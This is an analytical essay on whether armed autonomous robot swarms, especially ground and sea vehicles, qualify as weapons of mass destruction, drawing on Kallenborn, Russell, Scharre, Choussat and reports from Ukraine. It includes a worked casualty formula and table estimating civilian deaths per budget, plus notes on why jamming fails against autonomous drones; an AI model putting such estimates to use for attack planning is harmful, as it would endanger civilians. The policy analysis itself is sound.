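# Armed Ground and Sea Robot Swarms: Could They Be Weapons of Mass Destruction, and Should They Be Limited?

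## What is a robot swarm, and when does a weapon count as one of mass destruction?

A robot swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that share information and adjust their behaviour to one another to reach a common goal. The vehicles may fly, drive, sail or travel underwater. The United States, China, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom are all developing military swarms. Some analysts argue that a large armed swarm that picks its own targets is a weapon of mass destruction (WMD), the term governments use for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

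The best-known version of this argument comes from Zachary Kallenborn, an American security consultant who specialises in uncrewed systems and WMD terrorism. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, Kallenborn defined a "drone" as any unmanned platform on land, at sea, in the air or in space. By that definition, a column of armed tracked robots and a flotilla of armed uncrewed boats are both drone swarms. But nearly all the article's examples are aircraft: Intel's displays of up to 2,018 drones flying together, a 2018 attack by Syrian rebels with crude home-made drones, and the flying killer robots of the fictional video *Slaughterbots*. It mentions the US Navy's swarming boats only briefly and gives no example of a mobile ground robot. It is therefore an open question whether the argument also applies to vehicles that cannot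 fly. Answering it requires defining "swarm" and "mass destruction" carefully, because people use each term in several incompatible ways.

### Swarms and drones en masse

*Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for the US Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies, sets two conditions for a swarm: its members pursue a shared objective, and they change their behaviour by themselves in response to what they communicate to one another. The members can be miles apart and need not be alike. Some may carry sensors, while others relay messages or carry weapons. If the swarm loses a member, the rest can rearrange themselves to compensate.

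Drones en masse are many uncrewed vehicles used at once without communicating with each other. People coordinate them, either live or through a plan fixed in advance, so human attention limits how large and complicated the operation can get. It is far easier to mount than a swarm because it works with ordinary commercial drones, and Kallenborn expects non-state groups in particular to struggle with anything more. Much of what the press calls swarming is actually drones en masse. CEPA's *Drone Swarms Herald an Age of Excitement and Angst* describes Russia's "swarms" over Ukraine as many one-way attack drones hitting single targets without coordinating among themselves.

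"Swarming" is also the name of a much older human tactic. The strategists John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, whom Kallenborn quotes, describe it as a deliberately coordinated way to "strike from all directions" in repeated pulses. Mongol horse archers fought this way in the 12th and 13th centuries. A robot swarm is well suited to the tactic but does not have to use it.

How many robot swarms exist today depends on how strictly one reads the definition. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet — But They Could*, read it very strictly. They ask the reader to picture two groups of 500 drones. In one, a single operator directs scripted formations, and each drone picks a nearby enemy for itself. In the other, the drones keep a common picture of the situation, divide the targets among themselves one to one, and carry on when they lose contact with headquarters. Only the latter counts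 as a swarm for Bates and Quick, who rule out anything with a central controller or a designated leader, and who reported in August 2025 that they had found no true swarm anywhere. (Bates runs a company that sells software of the kind they say is missing.)

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, uses the word "swarm" much more loosely. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026) applies it to the hardware and software that let one operator control many platforms, which includes much of what Kallenborn would call drones en masse. Even with this broader definition, it finds that swarms have appeared in live-fire trials but not on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. The nearest thing to an exception is Ukrainian units' use of AI-linked groups of three to eight drones more than 100 times, according to a Wall Street Journal report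 relayed by The Cipher Brief.

Drone light shows can blur the distinction between a swarm and drones en masse. Kallenborn's study cites the thousand drones of the 2018 Olympics as an example of complex swarm behaviour. RUSI describes Chinese light shows as entirely pre-programmed, and if the Olympic show worked the same way, it was drones en masse by Kallenborn's own definition. The distinction matters because he also uses such displays as evidence that swarms are easy to scale up. They show that many aircraft can fly at once without colliding, but not that thousands of vehicles can coordinate in combat, which is harder.

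Coordination may matter less for mass killing, though, than the word "swarm" suggests. A thousand armed vehicles carry the same munitions whether or not they communicate with each other. Coordination affects how efficiently they use those munitions and how few people can run them.

### Ground robots and sea drones

A ground robot is an uncrewed vehicle that moves on land by wheels, tracks or legs. RUSI reports that in one American project on remote demining, a ground robot served as the launch vehicle for 20 aerial drones. A sea drone is an uncrewed vessel that travels on or under the water. Kallenborn's study cites a US Navy test, carried out by 2020, of a swarm of four drone boats. Ukraine has sent out uncrewed boats carrying small aircraft that destroyed costly Russian air defences. Boeing has built a large uncrewed submarine, the Orca, for the US Navy, but it is a single vessel, and none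 of these cases shows an armed underwater swarm in combat.

In two of these examples, the American ground robot and the Ukrainian boats, the vehicles carried aircraft, and in the Ukrainian raids the aircraft destroyed the targets. Kallenborn allows for swarms that mix vehicles from several domains, and such mixtures may well be the most practical use of robots on land and water. But if a boat launches flying drones that kill people, we learn little about how dangerous a swarm of boats would be without the drones. The surface vehicle adds reach and endurance. RUSI puts the endurance of ground robots with hybrid diesel-electric engines at scores of hours, far longer than a small battery-powered aircraft can stay up. Ground and sea vehicles may therefore do better than aircraft on persistence, meaning how long a weapon can stay in an area and remain a threat.

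### From remote control to full autonomy

At the simplest level of control, one person steers one vehicle and decides when it fires. An autopilot takes over part of the steering, so the operator sets a destination or route and the vehicle follows it. Further software lets one person direct a group. The vehicles keep their distance from each other, avoid obstacles and perhaps turn back when jammed, while the person still chooses the targets. According to RUSI, a 2007 study predicted that one operator would never reliably manage more than five vehicles, but one operator can now manage about 100. At the next level, the machine can help to recognise targets. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, which struck Russian strategic bombers in 2025, used 117 partially autonomous drones with autopilot software and machine vision. At the last level, the vehicle moves, selects targets and attacks with no further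 human action.

Kallenborn breaks this last step into two abilities, self-mobility and self-targeting, and calls a weapon fully autonomous only if it has both. South Korea's SGR-A1 gun turret, which guards the demilitarised zone, can target by itself but cannot move. Anti-tank mines and sea mines, which are much older, are autonomous weapons in the usual sense because, once active, they attack whatever sets them off, but they stay roughly where someone put them. Autonomous weapons therefore existed on land and at sea long before anyone worried about aerial swarms, but giving them mobility is new. Kallenborn illustrates the difference with a self-targeting turret on the Antarctic ice, which threatens almost nobody until someone gives it wheels and it can reach a research station.

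Kallenborn calls an armed swarm with both abilities an armed, fully autonomous drone swarm (AFADS). He argues that AFADS are WMDs because they could kill on a mass scale and could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers. He does not extend this claim to swarms whose targets people choose. But he expects size to push armies towards full autonomy, since nobody could supply an operator for every attack drone in a swarm of tens of thousands.

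That seems right about one operator per drone, but people can still make decisions without controlling each drone. A commander might approve an area, a type of target or a time limit for a hundred vehicles at once. Whether this counts as human control depends partly on whether one looks for autonomy in the vehicles or in the software that commands them. Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026) summarises a brief by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They object that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons focuses on what each munition does. Software that assigns targets across hundreds of platforms may already be selecting the targets, even if every vehicle under it only follows orders. This is a serious gap for swarms, because an inspector could check each robot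 and find nothing autonomous about its targeting, even though no person picked the targets.

### What counts as mass destruction

The closest thing to an international definition of WMD comes from the early United Nations. It covers atomic weapons, radioactive weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the others on the list. Only the last category could include a robot swarm.

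This wording comes from the Commission for Conventional Armaments in 1948. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs credits the commission in *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), and the United Nations' library record, *Commission for Conventional Armaments* (1948), dates the commission's resolutions to 12 August of that year. Kallenborn's study wrongly attributes the wording to the General Assembly in 1946, and *In Defense of 'WMD'* (Kallenborn, 2020) repeats that date. The confusion probably goes back to the General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, which called for the elimination of atomic weapons and others "adaptable to mass destruction" but did not define them. The difference matters because a commission's working definition carries less authority than a resolution of the whole Assembly.

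The commission could instead have defined weapons of mass destruction by their effect, without listing any weapons. Time's *ARMAMENTS* reports that Franklin Lindsay, a US adviser, proposed counting any invention that could do as much harm to people and property as an earthquake, a famine, a flood or a plague.

Definitions have multiplied since. Seth Carus, a scholar at the US National Defense University, surveyed them, and Enemark (2011), in *Farewell to WMD*, reports that the 2006 edition of the survey found more than 40. Kallenborn takes from Carus the finding that the US government alone has used 20, which fall into six groups:

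- nuclear, biological and chemical weapons
- the same, plus radiological weapons (the set known as CBRN)
- CBRN weapons plus high explosives
- CBRN weapons, but only if they cause massive destruction or kill large numbers
- any weapon that causes massive destruction or kills large numbers
- anything that causes mass destruction or mass disruption, possibly including cyberattacks

Kallenborn points out that these definitions use only two ideas. One defines WMD by type of weapon and the other by effect, and the fourth group combines them. Defining by type makes it easy to classify a known weapon, but it gives no reason for the list and so no way to judge a new weapon. Defining by effect can include too much, such as very large conventional bombs, the airliners of 11 September 2001, and arguably a chemical plant that somebody might attack.

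The choice of definition can determine whether a robot swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction (WMD), regardless of how destructive it is. In September 2025 a Tennessee man pleaded guilty to attempting to use a WMD. *Columbia Man Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes the weapon as one drone carrying an explosive, which he meant to fly into an electrical substation. The charge was possible because the federal criminal statute treats ordinary bombs as WMD. The Pentagon's definition, which Franklin (2019) quotes in *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem*, covers only chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons capable of great destruction or mass casualties, and it excludes the means of delivery where that is separable from the weapon. By this standard, 100,000 robots with conventional explosives would not be WMD even if they destroyed a city. If they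 carried a chemical agent, the agent would be the WMD and the robots, if separable from it, would be only its means of delivery.

The UN wording is more open to evidence, but it doesn't specify which of the listed weapons a new weapon must be comparable to. Kallenborn observes that some chemical and biological weapons kill very few people; an assassin used the toxin ricin to kill one man, the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov. If matching that is enough, handguns are WMD. This reading is rather strained, since one can just as well compare a new weapon with what chemical weapons do when armies use them at scale. But even the more sensible reading leaves a gap of several orders of magnitude between a gas attack and a nuclear bomb, and a swarm could easily fall within it.

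### Whether to keep the term

Some scholars would rather drop the term "weapons of mass destruction". Enemark weighs the case for doing so, starting with the "profound uncertainty" about its meaning. Critics also complain that the term groups together weapons of very different power, and that politicians can exploit the confusion. Their standard example is the 2003 Iraq War. Iraq was accused of hiding chemical and biological weapons, and the term put these in the same category as nuclear bombs.

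In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), that applied the label to illicit fentanyl and its main precursor chemicals. Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* warns that a trend of such designations could dilute the controls on nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. Applying the label to robot swarms could do the same.

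Kallenborn grants that the term is vague but thinks the replacements are worse. "CBRN" is precise, yet it too groups unlike things, putting radiological weapons, which are unlikely to kill many people quickly, beside nuclear ones. More importantly, it offers no test for weapons not yet invented, whereas "mass destruction" at least leads people to ask what made the old weapons special. He also doubts that the label misleads the public. In a 2012 Washington Post poll, 17 percent of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria's civil war, rising to 63 percent if Syria used chemical weapons on its people. Because the question named chemical weapons, people were not reacting to a vague phrase that made them think of nuclear bombs.

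The point about future weapons is a good one, but the poll is weaker support than it looks. If naming chemical weapons is enough to move opinion, then the WMD label didn't cause the shift, and there is little reason to expect it to move opinion when applied to robots. People also don't need the label to ask how many people a weapon could kill and whether it can spare civilians, which are the questions Kallenborn thinks it raises.

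The label does have practical consequences. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty restrict where states may place WMD but don't define the term, so a swarm that counted as WMD would fall under both. Agencies and export-control bodies that now deal with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons could also take on swarms, as Kallenborn recommends. The label could affect decisions about war too. President Obama drew a "red line" over chemical weapons in Syria in 2012, and President Trump ordered strikes there in 2017 and 2018. One expert PolitiFact consulted about the fentanyl order thought the label could serve as a "political hook for military action", though presidents already claim such broad powers that they hardly need one.

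Kallenborn notes that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council have joined the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while China, Russia and the United States have stayed out of the landmine treaty. He would like limits on swarms to be as widely accepted as the first group. But states negotiated each of those treaties separately, for a particular kind of weapon, and calling swarms WMD would not produce a similar one. Governments would still have to agree on which machines a treaty would cover, and a definition written with aircraft in mind might fit ground robots and sea drones badly.

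## Why are aerial swarms called weapons of mass destruction?

Kallenborn's 2020 study for the US Air Force examines a claim by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell had said that autonomous weapons will inevitably become WMD because nothing limits how many an attacker can launch. To count as WMD for the same reasons, ground robots and sea drones would have to match what small aircraft could do.

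### Russell's argument from scale

Russell put the argument to diplomats at United Nations arms talks in Geneva in 2015, and later set it out in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology. It goes roughly like this:

1. An autonomous weapon finds, selects and attacks people without anyone supervising it.
2. The number of weapons an attacker can use at once therefore no longer depends on the number of operators.
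3. Without a human on board or at the controls, a weapon can be far smaller and cheaper than a tank, an attack helicopter or a soldier with a gun, and factories can turn it out in bulk.
4. So the number of people an attacker can kill grows with the amount of hardware the attacker can buy.

In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell treats scalable killing as mass destruction by definition. Computer scientists call a service scalable if a thousand times as much hardware does a thousand times as much work. Russell gives the example of Google, which answers billions of queries a day with a lot of computers rather than billions of employees.

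Rifles are cheap too, and armies hold millions of them, but nobody calls them WMD. Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*, which reports an interview with Russell, points out that one person can't aim and fire thousands of rifles at once. A massacre with rifles needs many people willing to shoot. Russell's standard is whether somebody could "type a command, press 'return,' and wipe out a million people". By that standard, a swarm is different because it takes so few people to use one, and its total explosive power matters less.

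Russell also worries that a swarm could pick out people by sex, age or ethnic group, whereas a nuclear bomb kills everyone near it. And he worries that a war fought with swarms could go from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without anyone crossing a line as visible as the first use of a nuclear weapon.

Russell's argument depends on the weapons being small and cheap as well as autonomous, so it doesn't automatically extend to ground and sea robots. He told Breaking Defense, "I'm not too worried about vast autonomous swarms of battle tanks." A new American M1A2 tank costs around $9 million, and removing the crew would make it cheaper, but nowhere near cheap enough for a government to stockpile huge numbers in secret.

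### Kallenborn's three tests

Because the definitions of WMD conflict, Kallenborn, instead of picking one, looks at why governments treat these weapons separately. He finds three reasons: the degree of harm, morality and the method of action.

Kallenborn's benchmarks for degree of harm include the chemical weapons of the First World War, which caused more than 1.3 million casualties and about 90,000 deaths. He thinks swarms can pass any threshold because an army can always add more drones. Ten thousand drones with large bombs and missiles would be enough, but so would ten thousand crewed bombers. The example therefore distinguishes a swarm from an ordinary air force only when combined with Russell's point about operators. Kallenborn also grants that swarms are less lethal than traditional WMD, and that in 2020 there was no case of a true swarm attacking anyone from which to measure the harm.

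The moral objection to WMD is that their users cannot avoid killing civilians, because wind carries gas and germs and a nuclear blast covers too large an area. A swarm whose targets people choose is no worse in this respect than any other long-range weapon. Kallenborn thinks armed, fully autonomous drone swarms (AFADS) do meet this criterion for WMD, because their software could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers.

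Swarms do not meet the last criterion because they carry ordinary guns and explosives, whereas nuclear, chemical and biological weapons harm people through radiation, poisoning and disease.

AFADS meet two of the three tests, and Kallenborn counts that as enough. He has some justification, since radiological weapons appear on most lists of WMD and, by his own account, don't easily cause mass casualties. But the method of action is the reason for gas masks, vaccines and radiation detectors, and for much of the work of the agencies that provide them. Those agencies' expertise would be of limited use against machines carrying ordinary explosives. This weakens one of the practical reasons for using the label, which was to make those agencies responsible for dealing with swarms.

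Russell and Kallenborn worry about nearly opposite things, so their arguments can't simply be added together. Swarms meet Kallenborn's moral test only because they are bad at recognising targets. Russell now thinks the campaign against autonomous weapons made a strategic mistake by concentrating on accidental targeting, because the greater danger is that someone will use them against civilians on purpose. If recognition software became excellent, AFADS would no longer meet Kallenborn's moral test, but a swarm ordered to kill one ethnic group would become more dangerous.

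### How much autonomy mass killing needs

In July 2026 Felix Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argued that the shortage of fully autonomous drones at the front in Ukraine is poor evidence that a weapon of mass killing is far away. Most small attack drones there still have human pilots, which Choussat (2026) attributes to the difficulty of the job. A battlefield drone has to avoid its own side's troops, see through camouflage and decoys, and often damage something armoured. An attacker who means to kill civilians indiscriminately faces none of these problems and could use much cruder software.

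This seems right as far as the engineering goes. Single aircraft can already choose targets. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose its own target, although it relied on a map drawn by people. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russia now has some drone designs that can find, select and strike targets without an operator, and that it attacked Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026.

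But armies have little reason to buy hundreds of thousands of drones that are too crude for the battlefield. Choussat accepts that most countries lack a motive to acquire them, and expects demand to come from weaker states that want a deterrent or want to arm terrorist proxies. If Choussat is right, the main obstacle to such weapons is motive, which is much harder to forecast than software.

### Working out the deaths

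A simple formula makes the assumptions visible:

**deaths = (budget ÷ unit cost) × share that reach people × deaths per vehicle that does**

An attacker with $25 million could buy 50,000 drones at $500 each, Choussat's figure for the cheap explosive drones now in use. Choussat also says that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets. If that rate held here, 12,500 would arrive, and if each killed one person, 12,500 people would die.

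The best-known number in this debate comes from the same calculation, though the working is not shown. In a 2021 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Kallenborn wrote that a swarm would need only 39,000 armed drones to do as much harm as the Nagasaki bomb, and perhaps fewer if each could hurt several people. In an earlier study, he put the deaths at Nagasaki between 39,000 and 80,000. The swarm figure evidently uses the low end of that range and assumes that every drone works and kills one person. If three quarters failed, the swarm would need 156,000 drones, at a cost of $78 million. That is still very little for a military programme, so the failure rate alone does not refute the argument.

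The other inputs are weaker, because they come from piloted drones on a battlefield and the formula applies them to autonomous drones among civilians. Choussat, for example, expects the price of a drone that can search for people by itself to be perhaps thousands of dollars at first. An earlier issue of Kryzhanivska's brief reports that Ukraine set aside about €30 billion for 9 million drones in 2026, or roughly €3,300 each. That average presumably includes large long-range models as well as small ones, but it is more than six times the price used in the example.

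Deaths per drone are even harder to estimate. Militarnyi's *Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces Set New Record* (2026) gives the force's own figures for 8 November 2026, the deadliest day it had recorded. Its pilots flew 5,217 strike sorties, killed 281 Russian soldiers and wounded 520. That is about one death for every 19 sorties, failures included. Many of those sorties had other targets, and the force also hit 719 shelters and dugouts, 153 vehicles and other pieces of equipment, and more than 400 drones. Soldiers at the front also spread out and dig in, unlike people in a city. The Ukrainian rate is therefore probably too low for an attack on unprotected civilians, but one death per arriving drone could be too high once people know an attack is under way and get indoors.

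This is what $25 million buys under different assumptions, counting a euro as a dollar for simplicity:

| Assumptions | Drones bought | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| $500 each, a quarter arrive, one death per arrival | 50,000 | 12,500 |
| $500 each, 281 deaths per 5,217 sorties | 50,000 | about 2,700 |
| $3,300 each, a quarter arrive, one death per arrival | about 7,600 | about 1,900 |
| $3,300 each, 281 deaths per 5,217 sorties | about 7,600 | about 400 |

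The results differ by a factor of about thirty. All of them are massacres, but none matches the death toll at Nagasaki, though a richer attacker could in theory reach it. In *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, a 2021 talk from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, Kallenborn compared swarms to chemical weapons, to biological weapons that don't spread from person to person, and only "potentially" to small nuclear weapons. The comparison to chemical weapons fits these results best.

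Russia's current drone use provides another check. *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours* (Katola, 2026) gives that figure for a day in December and adds that the number passed 10,000 on one day in October. At the December rate, Russia uses 39,000 attack drones in under five days, but Ukraine does not lose 39,000 people in that time. Russia is fighting an army with extensive defences and is not trying to kill one civilian with each drone. Still, the comparison shows that the number of deaths can't be inferred from the number of drones alone. This weakens Russell's analogy with Google. A thousand times as many computers can answer a thousand times as many queries, but deaths need not rise in proportion to the number of drones, because as an attack goes on, the easiest victims are already dead, the others hide, and several drones may go after the same person.

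### *Slaughterbots* and its critics

Russell came to believe that slides and speeches would not win the argument, so in 2017 he made the short film *Slaughterbots* with a film-effects company and money from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against autonomous weapons. In the film, an arms manufacturer shows off a tiny quadcopter that uses face recognition to hunt people. Unknown attackers then use such drones to murder politicians and students. The film premiered that November at the Geneva talks, where the Russian ambassador dismissed such weapons as science fiction that could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. By the end of 2018, the film had more than 70 million views.

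Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also called it "very much science fiction", in an op-ed that CNAS (2017) excerpted. But he had different reasons. Scharre agreed that the technology existed. He objected to four assumptions, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes from the op-ed:

- governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction
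- there are no effective defences against them
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists
- terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks

Scharre thought these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied, concluding that they and many other experts still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction" (quoted in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances*, 2018). They also argued that an arms race in such weapons would shift power from states to groups that treaties don't bind.

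Nine years after the film, some points on Scharre's list have held up better than others. Ukraine's 9 million drones show that a country at war can acquire them in large numbers, which many readers in 2017 would have doubted. But Ukraine buys them to fight an army, and no government is known to have stockpiled micro-drones to kill civilians.

The claim about defences was an exaggeration in the film, and Scharre was right to attack it. Kallenborn lists lasers, microwave weapons, machine guns, jamming, nets and other drones, and cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market. There are far more ways to stop a drone than to stop a nuclear or chemical attack. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Neutralizes Nearly 5,000 Russian Shahed Drones in October, General Staff Says* (2026) puts the month's total at 4,859 for that one family of long-range drones. (This isn't a success rate, because it leaves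 out how many got through.)

Choussat replies that today's defences exploit weaknesses that autonomy will remove. Jamming, the most important defence in Ukraine, cuts a drone off from its pilot or from satellite navigation, so it has little effect on a drone that needs neither. Shooting down cheap drones often costs more than the drones did. Protecting a city also means installing defences across all of it in advance, without knowing whether an attack will come. This last problem seems the most serious, because defences good enough for an air base or a stretch of front could leave most of a population uncovered. Kallenborn too expects civilians to have little or no protection.

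Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek wrote in Small Wars Journal in 2022 that terrorists could easily get many drones but would struggle to control them together. In 2018, for example, Syrian rebels sent 13 home-made drones against two Russian bases. Russia said that it had stopped them all and suffered no injuries. The attackers claimed to have destroyed an air-defence missile launcher, but Kallenborn found nothing to confirm this.

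In a 2021 article, Kallenborn concludes that the spread of swarms is "virtually inevitable" because engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used commercial parts to design the swarm of 103 small drones that the Pentagon tested in 2016. But in a later chapter in *Swarming Drones*, he says that swarms need a strong industrial base to sustain them. Both claims can be true, because swarms are easy to prototype but hard to mass-produce. Russell told Breaking Defense much the same, and he wants a treaty with inspections because inspectors might find a factory even though they could not find every workshop.

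Scharre ended the exchange in an op-ed that CNAS (2018) excerpted, writing that people who agree about what is technically possible can still disagree about what will happen. He attributed this as much to politics and institutions as to engineering. The film's terrorist plot depends on all four of Scharre's assumptions. A state that attacked a city with its own drones would not need the two about terrorists, so the case for calling swarms WMD can hold even if the film's plot is implausible.

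### How large armed swarms have become

Kallenborn cites light shows as evidence of how large swarms can grow. One example in his 2021 article is a Chinese display of 3,051 pre-programmed drones, then a world record. Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher on military technology, had already confirmed in *Drone swarms: coming (sometime) to a war near you* (2021) that the drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics did not interact, so they were drones en masse rather than a true swarm. Verbruggen says the same of an Indian army display of 75 drones, which India had presented as one.

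Swarming is much harder in combat. Small, cheap drones have little power to spare for computing, sensors and communication, and coordination uses a lot of bandwidth. Most research happens in simulations or laboratories. In December 2020 the US military's Golden Horde programme tested two weapons designed to cooperate, and they hit the wrong target.

Militaries have since used real swarms in combat, but only small ones. In May 2021, Israel became the first state to do so, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *A Plague On The Horizon* (2024). The swarm's task was to locate Hamas militants and pass on their positions for later attacks. Artem Veselov's *Drone Swarms: Where Tactics End and Strategy Begins* (August 2026) reports that some Ukrainian systems show real swarm behaviour. An operator sets the mission and the target area, and the drones divide scouting and attack roles among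 themselves and adjust to losses. Veselov writes that coordinating "three, eight, or even twenty-five" drones is a real technical step but still far from running hundreds. Soldiers were also using group control to carry supplies and had doubled their deliveries within a month, the Ukrainian news site Texty reported in November 2026 in *Ціла група дронів одночасно* ("A whole group of drones at once").

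A swarm of 39,000 drones would be more than 1,500 times as large as one of 25. This gap is a serious objection to the claim that armies have, or nearly have, a swarm that could destroy a city. It weakens Russell's argument less, because that argument requires drones to work without operators but not to coordinate with one another. Thousands of drones that each looked for a victim independently would waste much effort but would still kill people. A better measure of that danger would be the largest number of self-targeting drones anyone has launched together. The raids on Kyiv suggest dozens at most. One Ukrainian analyst, whose work Kryzhanivska summarises, counted 60 to 65 jet-powered drones over 48 hours and believes Russia was using the city to calibrate the drones' AI guidance.

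### Whether swarms would deter anyone

Kallenborn considers four purposes for which states want WMD: killing large numbers of people, deterring an enemy, assassination, and keeping an enemy out of an area. How well a swarm would serve these purposes depends on the harm it can do, the available defences, its stealth and its persistence. He rates swarms as highly effective for mass killing, especially against infantry and civilians. He thinks states would mostly prefer something less conspicuous for assassination. Keeping an enemy out of an area is difficult because small aircraft run on batteries, and a swarm probably lasts only as long as its least persistent member.

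He is most sceptical about using swarms for deterrence, which nuclear weapons do far better. A deterrent has to be reliable, and a swarm may not deter an enemy who expects to shoot down or disable much of it.

Choussat disagrees, but is making a different comparison, with chemical and biological weapons. Chemical weapons are hard to spread over a city, and biological weapons might come back to infect the country that used them, so a swarm looks controllable and quick by comparison. For a state that can't get nuclear weapons, this could be the comparison that matters. Neither view settles whether swarms are WMD, because chemical weapons are also poor deterrents and everyone counts them as WMD. But the view governments accept does affect how many swarms there will be. A government that shares Kallenborn's view has little reason to build a stockpile whose only clear advantage is in killing soldiers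 in the open and civilians.

### What ground robots and sea drones would have to match

Six conditions carry the aerial argument, and each may turn out differently on land or at sea:

- **Numbers.** An attacker must be able to build and launch thousands of vehicles at once with few operators. Aircraft have reached the thousands per day in Ukraine, mostly with people guiding them or on preset routes.
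- **Cost.** Every rise in the price of a vehicle cuts the number of vehicles in proportion. At the price of Russell's tank, $25 million buys two.
- **Access to people.** Small aircraft can cross walls, rivers and traffic, and can reach people almost anywhere outdoors. The formula's "share that reach people" hides this advantage, because it takes for granted that there is a way to get there.
- **Lethality.** A larger vehicle can carry more and might kill several people where a small drone kills one. That could make up for smaller numbers, provided that the people are close together.
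- **Defences.** Some of those that work against aircraft fail elsewhere: Kallenborn notes that nets are no use against ground or surface drones. Ordinary obstacles and anti-tank weapons, on the other hand, may work better against a robot on the ground than against anything in the air.
- **Persistence.** The formula counts a single attack and leaves out time. A vehicle that can wait for days may go on killing, or keep people away from food and medical care, long after a small aircraft's battery would have run out.

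## Could ground robot swarms kill on the same scale?

Nearly all the evidence about armed ground robots in combat comes from the war in Ukraine. Both sides use ground robots, mostly to carry supplies, and people steer almost all of them.

### Robot assaults in Ukraine

In early December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without sending in infantry. The Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones* quotes a brigade spokesman as saying the attack used "dozens of units of robotic and unmanned equipment". These included first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using an onboard camera, and ground robots armed with machine guns. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine military deploys dozens of ground robots, UAVs, FPV drones* also lists unmanned turrets. Because "dozens"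 covers both ground and air machines, the number of armed ground robots may have been small.

These accounts all trace back to the brigade. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024), a daily bulletin from an American think tank, attributed the news to the brigade's spokesman and qualified it with "reportedly". The Counteroffensive (2025), a news outlet that interviewed some of the unit's officers, described a successful test that had at first seemed likely to fail. Even UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine conducts the first ever assault done exclusively with drones*, from a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, cautioned that robots still had trouble with reliability, coordination and adapting to real combat, and that nobody had built one that could replace a soldier.

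Almost two years later, Ukraine apparently tried a larger attack. Russian Telegram channels reported in November 2026 that Ukraine's Third Army Corps had sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian positions near Lyman, in the Donetsk region, and that Russian forces had repelled them. According to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, the channels counted 18 robots with anti-tank launchers, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight meant to blow themselves up. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, credits Russian drones with stopping the attack but expects the defeat to matter little because Ukraine is building ground robots "by the tens of thousands".

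The figure of 28 may be too high, because an army has some reason to exaggerate an attack it says it beat. Most of the robots carried arms meant for bunkers and vehicles, whereas the argument about weapons of mass destruction concerns weapons that hunt people.

Ukraine has also used much heavier vehicles. In *Ukraine turns old BTR into rolling bomb* (Mukhina, 2026), a battalion commander says his troops converted an old armoured personnel carrier into a remote-controlled bomb and drove it into Russian lines.

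### Supply runs and losses

Assaults like these are a small part of what ground robots do. The defence ministry counted 203,019 supply and evacuation missions between January and November 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The monthly figure rose from 7,511 in January to 14,059 in May, 25,136 in August and 31,769 in November. Troops log each mission in the army's battlefield software, and specialists at Brave1, a government defence-technology body, check the results.

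By November, Ukrainian ground robots were making about a thousand trips a day, which shows that a country at war can use them in large numbers. By comparison, Ukraine's drone force flew more than 5,000 sorties on its deadliest day that month, counting only strikes.

It is unclear how many more missions involved combat. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* described the August total as a mixture of supply, evacuation and combat. The ministry's later figure for August is almost the same, but it supposedly covers only supply and evacuation. Either combat missions were too few to change the total much, or one of the descriptions is imprecise. Ukraine publishes a count of the people its drone pilots have killed, but it doesn't seem to publish one for its ground robots.

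Loss rates are just as hard to establish. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, contrasts that claim with the Ukrainian General Staff's tally of 3,213 for the whole war since 2022, as of 23 November. The figure for 2026 is higher than the total for the war, so the two must count different things, perhaps hits in one case and confirmed losses in the other. Calculating a loss rate would also require knowing how many robots Russia sent out. Ukraine says the losses are forcing Russia to use troops and armour for supply runs again, which, if true, means the losses are heavy.

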